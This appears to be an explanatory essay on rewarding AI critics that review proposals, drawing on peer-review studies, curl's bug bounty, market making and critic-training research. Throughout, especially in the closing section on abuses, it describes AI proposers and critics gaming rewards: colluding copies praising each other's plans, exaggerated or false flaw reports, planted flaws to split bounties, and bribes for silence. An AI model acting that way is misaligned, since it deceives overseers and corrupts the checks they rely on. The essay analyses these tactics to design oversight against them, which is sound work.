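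The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, put 140 proposals through both distributed review and a panel. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that the applicants chose ten and the panel eleven, with only three in common. Two random selections would have had about 0.8 in common on average. The comparison can't show which group chose better, but the applicants' choices were not very stable. When the evaluators repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of 5.5 of the original ten proposals would still have received funding. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for 9 per cent.

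The UK's main public research funder, UKRI, has mostly reported gains in speed. Its pilot cut the time between the application deadline and the decision by 53 to 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a 2025–26 competition in which the applicants' reviews only determined which applications went to an independent panel. A hospital could copy this, but proposers would still have a reason to keep strong rivals off the shortlist.

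More direct evidence that competitors give lower marks comes from a professional society's conferences. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias* analysed 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters and found that reviewers who had submitted posters themselves gave lower average ratings than those who had not. They may have been sabotaging rivals, or they may have overrated their own work, the bias the study was testing for, and judged other posters worse by comparison. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* examined 38,250 reports for a Swiss funder and found that reviewers based in Switzerland gave lower scores than those abroad. Again, they may have been marking down competitors, or they may have known the local research better.

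### Changing the reward and nothing else

An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only what reviewers stand to gain. In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had 144 people in groups of nine create images on a computer and submit them to exhibitions. In each round, participants also scored three of the others' images from 0 to 10, and high-scoring images went on display.

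In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed reward. In the competitive condition, the successful artists shared the reward. If four artists share 12 tokens, each gets 3, but if one of them keeps another out, the remaining three get 4 each. The fixed reward removed this motive to exclude rivals, much as an impartial rule would.

In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, one of the researchers reports that under competition, some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed less with each other. To judge the images independently, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the experiment. Balietti and colleagues found that competition made the images more varied and innovative, but not significantly more creative. Competition also led reviewers to reject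 more images, including good ones, so the average quality of the displayed work did not improve.

More low-quality images were accepted with the fixed reward. This fits the worry that reviewers with nothing at stake are too lenient, but the participants also produced different images in the two conditions.

The result probably carries over to AI proposers in one respect. A reviewer that gains from a rival's rejection has a reason to score it unfairly, and removing the gain removes that reason. But the reviewers in the study gave only a number for something that is largely a matter of taste, whereas a head of IT can ask system B for the maintenance log behind a low score, which makes sabotage harder.

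### When the proposers are copies of one model

Impartial rules are designed for participants that each care only about their own success. If systems A to F are copies of one model, a developer may train them all on their combined reward. When one plan must win, that total is the same whatever the reviewers write, so they have no reason to lie or to look for flaws. When the head of IT can reject every plan, the copies get no reward if all are rejected, so each reviewer has an incentive to praise the candidate plans. Rewarding each copy only for its own plan's success would remove this incentive, but the copies would again get no reward for their reviews.

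Rewarding agreement would work even worse if the proposers were copies of one another. If all six overlook the backup and rank the plans identically, Merrifield and Saari's formula gives each a perfect score.

Adding reviewers also helps less when they are copies of the same model. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* quotes a UK government unit's finding that the consistency of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three human reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Nine copies of a model would tend to share the same errors, so averaging their scores would not cancel those errors out.

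If the six proposers come from several models, the hospital can toss one coin per model instead of one per system, so that copies never review each other. This would also prevent copies from favouring each other's plans because they resemble their own, a bias that Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in AI judges. But if one model writes most of the good plans, all of those plans will drop out whenever that model is assigned to review. If every proposer is a copy of the same model, none can review the others independently, and the hospital has to find a critic elsewhere.

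## Paying critics for confirmed flaws instead of for defeating plans

A reviewer that gains nothing from its verdict has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to read the plans carefully. The hospital could give it a reason to read carefully by paying for every flaw that proves real, regardless of what then happens to the plan. Many software projects pay such rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report security faults. An AI critic would instead receive a reward in training for each confirmed flaw.

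How the hospital calculates the payment affects which flaws a critic looks for and whether the critic benefits from staying silent about a sound plan.

| What earns the reward | Flaws that all the plans share | Minor flaws | Silence about a sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the contest | Nothing, or a loss | Pay only if they might tip the decision | Earns nothing, so a false accusation may pay better |
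| A fixed sum per confirmed flaw | Pay in full | Pay as much as serious ones | Earns nothing, but a false report loses only the effort of writing it |
| A sum scaled to severity | Pay according to severity | Pay little | The same, with an added reason to exaggerate |
| A scaled sum, with a penalty for false reports | Pay according to severity | Pay little, and only if the critic is fairly sure | Avoids the penalty |
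| Moving the judge's belief | Pay if they change the judge's view of a plan | Pay little | Earns nothing, like an argument that changes nobody's mind |

A bounty works best for a critic with no plan of its own. In the earlier example, exposing a flaw in both plans lowered system B's chance of winning from 46.8 to 33.3 per cent. If the contract is worth 1,000 to system B, reporting the flaw loses it an expected 135, so a bounty of 100 is too small to make reporting worthwhile. System B may still report the flaw if it expects somebody else to do so anyway, since it would then lose the 135 either way and could collect the 100 by reporting first.

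### When a report is worth filing

Let a confirmed flaw earn the critic b, let a false report lose it k, and let writing the report take effort worth c. A critic that thinks its report has a probability p of being confirmed gains by filing it if

p · b − (1 − p) · k − c > 0,

which means that p must be greater than

(k + c) / (b + k).

With a bounty of 100, a penalty of 25 and no filing effort, the critic should report any flaw it is more than 20 per cent sure of. If filing takes effort worth 5, the threshold rises to 24 per cent.

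Without the penalty, the threshold would be only 5 per cent and would depend entirely on the effort of writing a report. If a language model cut that effort from 5 to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent, and almost any suspicion would be worth filing. With the penalty, the same change would lower the threshold only from 24 to about 20 per cent.

The hospital can set the penalty to suit its workload. If checking a report takes staff time worth 200 and finding a real flaw is worth 1,000, the hospital wants only reports with at least a 20 per cent chance of being right. With a bounty of 100, a penalty of 25 produces that threshold if reports take no effort to write.

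Scaling the bounty to severity while keeping the penalty fixed has an awkward effect:

| Bounty | Threshold with a penalty of 25 | Threshold with a penalty of a quarter of the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 20% |

With the fixed penalty, critics report catastrophes they barely believe in and keep quiet about small flaws they think are probably real. Some of the catastrophe reports are useful, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can deserve a check, but the fixed penalty also gives critics a reason to call every flaw catastrophic. The hospital could instead have critics state each flaw's severity, set the penalty at a quarter of the bounty for that severity, and pay the bounty for the stated or the confirmed severity, whichever is lower. Exaggerating would then raise the possible penalty without raising the payment, and understating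 would lower the payment. A critic that is more than 20 per cent sure a flaw is real would do best to state its severity truthfully.

These thresholds only determine whether a critic reports a suspicion it already has. A critic will search for new flaws only if the bounty also covers the searches that find nothing. If one search in ten finds a flaw, a bounty of 100 justifies effort worth at most 10 per search. If five equally good critics search the same plan and only the first to report a flaw is paid, each can expect about a fifth of the bounties.

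### Who confirms the flaw

A checker has to decide which reports are true, and the checker's mistakes change which reports benefit the critic. If the penalty for a caught bluff is a quarter of the gain from a successful one, it stops deterring bluffs when the checker accepts more than one in five, as with false accusations in a contest. A critic would learn this in training, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' study did when it faced the weakened judge.

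The checker also shouldn't gain from the answer. System A can't be the one to confirm flaws in its own plan, and a head of IT who pays bounties out of the department's budget has a reason to call real flaws trivial. The hospital could ask a technician from outside the project instead.

Critics can do much of the checking by showing how to reproduce the flaws they report. In a guide to reporting security faults, Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, asks for a script that reproduces the fault on the developers' machines. Without one, the developers have to write it themselves. In September 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a serious fault in curl with a complete, reproducible demonstration, and the project's security team confirmed it within hours. System B could similarly submit the one patient record that plan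 A's copying tool fails to read.

A bounty can do little where nobody can confirm the flaw. Before the decision, a critic can't earn one for predicting medication errors, or for a correct but general sense that a 200-step plan will fail. If the hospital pays only for what it can confirm, critics will concentrate on missing documents and unreadable records, and may neglect larger dangers that are harder to prove.

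### curl's bug bounty

curl offered a bounty from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. According to the website CoClaw, which collected figures from Stenberg's posts, it helped to find 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, or at least $1,150 for each. By July 2025, however, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. Each report took up three or four members of the seven-person security team for between 30 minutes and three hours, which is 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 20 reports for every real vulnerability, the team was spending somewhere between 30 and 240 hours to confirm one. The bounty itself was probably the smaller expense.

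Language models had made false reports very easy to write, and the project had no effective penalty for them. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes what Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned reporters who used it, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Requiring a refundable deposit with every report might have worked better, because opening a new account would not recover a forfeited deposit. It would also have put off some honest volunteers.

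Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish trade site as saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so AI assistance was not the problem in itself.

Later events suggest that the money mattered less than it first seemed. In February 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the flood of reports had dried up substantially. He could not tell whether the cause was the end of the bounty or the project's move from HackerOne, a platform for such reports, to GitHub. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying, and reports picked up again. They were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate by Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April, and at more than one a day by his email of 5 June.

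These reports were much better. About 15 to 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. Better AI tools are at least as likely an explanation as the removal of the money driving away people who filed nonsense. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said in a conversation quoted by Willison (2026) that AI-written reports had become good across all open-source projects within about a month. Reporters also still received public credit for what they found, so the reward had not disappeared entirely.

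Good reports still need checking. If each took as long to check as in 2025, one a day would mean 45 to 360 hours of work a month for a small team, many of them volunteers. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes the relief and says the maintainers could return to reviewing other people's improvements to the program. Large numbers of reports then began arriving again, and since 26 October the project has required reporters to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. A hospital that invites AI critics to examine plan A should expect the same bottleneck and decide how many reports its technicians can check before it decides how much to pay.

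The ERROR programme, which researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, applies the idea to published research. It pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors are. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong and says so still earns the basic fee, but so can one who barely looks. The hospital could guard against that by secretly adding known flaws to some plans and paying the fee only to critics that find most of them.

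ERROR examines only papers whose authors agree to take part, so authors who suspect their work is wrong can refuse. The hospital can avoid this problem by making review a condition of entering the contest.

### Paying for a change of mind

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a reward that needs nobody to confirm individual flaws. His method, which Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, calls by that name because it resembles a betting market, uses two AI systems and a human. Applied to plan A, it would work like this:

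1. A forecaster predicts how likely the head of IT will think plan A is to succeed, once he has heard every relevant argument.
2. A critic writes a message designed to move that forecast as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The forecaster reads the message and revises its forecast, and the critic writes another. They continue until the forecast stops changing.
4. The head of IT reads the messages and gives his opinion. The forecaster's reward depends on how close its forecasts came to this opinion.

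In the simplest version, the critic's reward for each message is

|p_after − p_before|,

the size of the change in the forecast. Developers would keep the forecaster after training and discard the critic.

This rewards the critic for exposing flaws that both plans share, because the forecast is only about plan A. It also rewards the critic for defending a plan that the head of IT wrongly distrusts, which a bounty for flaws does not.

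The forecaster matters because rewarding the critic for changes in the judge's own opinion would encourage half-truths. Suppose the critic reveals that nobody has tested the backup, and the head of IT's confidence in plan A falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The critic then reveals that the supplier keeps a second, tested copy, and his confidence returns to 75. His confidence has moved by 95 points in total but ended only 5 points below where it started. A forecaster that expects the second message will hardly react to the first, so the critic gets little reward for splitting the information in this way. Hubinger hopes the same mechanism would discourage lies, since a lie that later arguments will expose does not change the final opinion. He would also let the critic question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings to find such lies.

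The forecaster cannot always predict what a critic will report next. Suppose the head of IT wants to know what share of 20 departments' records the copying tool can read. He counts every untested department as half, so his estimate starts at 50 per cent. If the tool can read 12 departments' records, a critic that reports all 20 results at once moves the estimate to 60 per cent and earns 10 points. If the critic reports them one at a time in random order, each result moves the estimate up or down by 2.5 points, and the critic earns 50 points for the same information.

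Paul Christiano had rejected a similar idea, Katja Grace's proposal for buying the truth from a liar, because the liar could split information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger would address this by training a critic to care only about its next message, so that it would give all the evidence on one side at once. He sees this as an advantage because he expects it to be easier to check that a system ignores its future messages than that it ignores future debates. It is an open question whether training can reliably produce such a system.

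Another objection, from the comments on Hubinger's essay, is that market making requires the head of IT to reach the right conclusion himself, whereas in a debate he only has to judge which of two arguments is better. If the task is to add up 200 numbers and each argument may cover only two, a debate needs about eight exchanges, because each exchange can halve the part of the sum in dispute, while market making would need around 200. Hubinger replied that critics could cite the forecaster's own answers to smaller questions, but the head of IT would then have to trust answers he had not checked.

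The method also depends on the judge, as debate does. If false arguments convince the head of IT more than true ones do, an accurate forecast of his opinion will be wrong about the plan. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version for groups of language models, in which an automated market maker sets a price for each claim and the models buy or sell based on the probability they assign to it.

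### Why partisans may search harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, made the strongest case for using critics who want a particular result instead of impartial ones. They asked how an organisation can motivate people to look for evidence when it can base their pay only on its final decision.

Suppose the hospital has set a date for the switch. There may be a good reason to bring it forward and a good reason to postpone it. The old system might be about to lose its security updates, for example, which would be a reason to switch sooner. The hospital moves the date if it learns of only one reason, and keeps it if it learns of both or neither. Looking for either reason takes effort worth 1 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

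A single investigator cannot be paid for an unchanged date, because it could earn that by doing nothing. So the hospital pays it when the date moves. The date moves 40 per cent of the time if the investigator looks for one reason, and only 48 per cent of the time if it looks for both, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. Since the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the payment has to be at least 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. At that payment, the hospital pays an average of 6 for effort worth 2.

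The hospital could instead pay one advocate if the date moves forward and another if it moves back. When both search, each wins 24 per cent of the time, so a payment of about 4.2 is enough, and the hospital pays 2 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, the advocates would still search, but no payment would persuade the single investigator to do both searches, because the second would cancel the first too often to improve the investigator's chance of being paid.

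In this version of the model, the advocates cannot forge evidence, and each looks only for evidence that helps its own side. An advocate that finds evidence for the other side has an incentive to hide it.

The advantage also disappears if the hospital can pay directly for evidence. A single investigator that earns 2.5 for each confirmed reason will look for both reasons, and costs the hospital 2 on average, the same as the two advocates. So a bounty is the better choice where the hospital can say in advance what counts as a flaw and somebody can confirm it. Partisan critics make more sense where the head of IT can recognise a persuasive objection but could not have written a rule for paying for it.

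### Training critics on the truth

If the correct answers are available, developers can reward an AI critic for being right. OpenAI's early work on critics relied on human assessments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, including ones the models had written. People who read the criticisms noticed about 50 per cent more flaws. The models were better at recognising a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it.

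CriticGPT followed in 2024. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert mistakes into code written by ChatGPT, so that the critic had known errors to find. On code with natural mistakes, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone. Both models are now well behind current systems, but the gap between recognising an error and explaining it has appeared again in recent training.

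In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic separately from the model that wrote the mathematical solutions, which they kept fixed. They used the correct answers to train the critic. In one experiment, the critic earned a reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. In the other, it earned a reward only if the weaker AI judge reached the correct verdict after reading what it wrote, and it improved slowly.

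The critic evidently could tell right solutions from wrong ones, so its trouble was persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge may have been too reluctant to abandon its first impression, but they did not investigate which. The task is also harder than ordinary debate, because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, and it cannot gain from blind spots that lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

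For the hospital, this suggests asking a critic for a verdict as well as an explanation. If the critic says that plan A will fail, and has been right about 90 per cent of similar plans, the head of IT has some reason to listen even if the explanation doesn't convince him. To train such a critic, the developers would need a large collection of past plans with known results, which are much harder to collect than mathematics problems.

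Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, compared a critic's success with that of the systems it was reviewing. They trained three small models to solve mathematics problems, and then three critics that read those solutions and gave answers of their own. Leaving aside a small adjustment for length, the signal used to train a critic was

2 × (R − G),

where R is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and G is the share of the three original solutions that were correct.

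| Correct original solutions | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | +2 | 0 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| Two of three | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| All three | 0 | −2 |

A critic earns the most for being right where everyone else was wrong, and nothing for repeating a correct answer. But in every row, being right earns 2 more than being wrong. The critic cannot change G, so its best answer to any problem is the same as if it were rewarded just for being correct. Subtracting G changes how strongly each example affects training.

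Across five sets of problems, the trained group averaged 41.9 per cent, a modest improvement on the 39.9 per cent for copies of the original model in the same arrangement. The critics corrected the original solvers' consensus on 19.6 per cent of questions, the highest rate of any model tested, but the rate for untrained copies was 18.5 per cent. That rate also depends on how many mistakes the solvers leave to correct. When Pulici and colleagues trained critics with a standard signal instead, the average fell by 0.8 points, which could have been chance.

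These critics never had to explain an error. In the hospital, they would be like a consultant who reads plans A and B and submits plan C, leaving the head of IT to work out what was wrong with the first two.

### How critics and proposers can abuse a bounty

The simplest way for critics to abuse this scheme is to report trivial flaws. Stenberg describes an AI scan of curl that produced 45 findings, of which the project confirmed 11 per cent as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs. One finding was wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the weakness it warned about. Many recent reports involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and a program with many settings has an almost unlimited number of these. A long plan can similarly go wrong through a great many unlikely coincidences. The hospital could refuse to pay for flaws below a certain severity, or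 limit each critic to three reports, so that a trivial report would take the place of a serious one.

Critics can also divide one flaw into several. A critic might report the untested backup four times, saying that the plan has no trial restore, no record of one, no staff trained to perform one and no time set aside for it. If the hospital pays per repair instead of per report, the four reports earn a single bounty, because scheduling a proper trial restore would fix all four problems.

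Planted flaws are harder to prevent because they are real. System A could leave an obvious mistake in plan A, tell system B where it is and share the bounty. If the mistake lowers system A's chance of winning a contract worth 1,000 by 3 percentage points, system A loses 30 on average while system B collects 100, so together they gain 70. The hospital can remove this profit by charging the bounty to the proposer whose plan contained the flaw. The 100 then moves from system A to system B, and the pair lose 30 overall.

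Charging the proposer for the bounty makes a different kind of collusion more attractive, in which the proposer pays the critic to keep quiet. If exposing the untested backup would lower system A's chance by 30 percentage points, system A would lose 300 and also have to pay the bounty of 100. It would pay system B up to 400 to keep quiet, and system B would accept anything over 100. Raising the bounty does not help if system A has to pay it, because the amount it would pay for silence rises equally. Having several independent critics does help. If five of them have found the flaw, each could collect 100 by reporting it, so system A would have to pay at least 500 to silence them all, which is more than the 400 it stands to lose.

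A developer can create the same problem in training without any deal between the systems. In the debate game of Kenton and colleagues, one model played both generator and critic, but it could not raise its combined reward by making mistakes for itself to find, because the two rewards always added up to 1. A bounty added from outside the game would increase that total. If the developer trained a single model on the sum of both roles' rewards, the model could then learn to write plans with flaws that are easy to find, confirm and repair. The developer could remove that incentive by rewarding each role only for its own results and subtracting every bounty from the proposer's reward.
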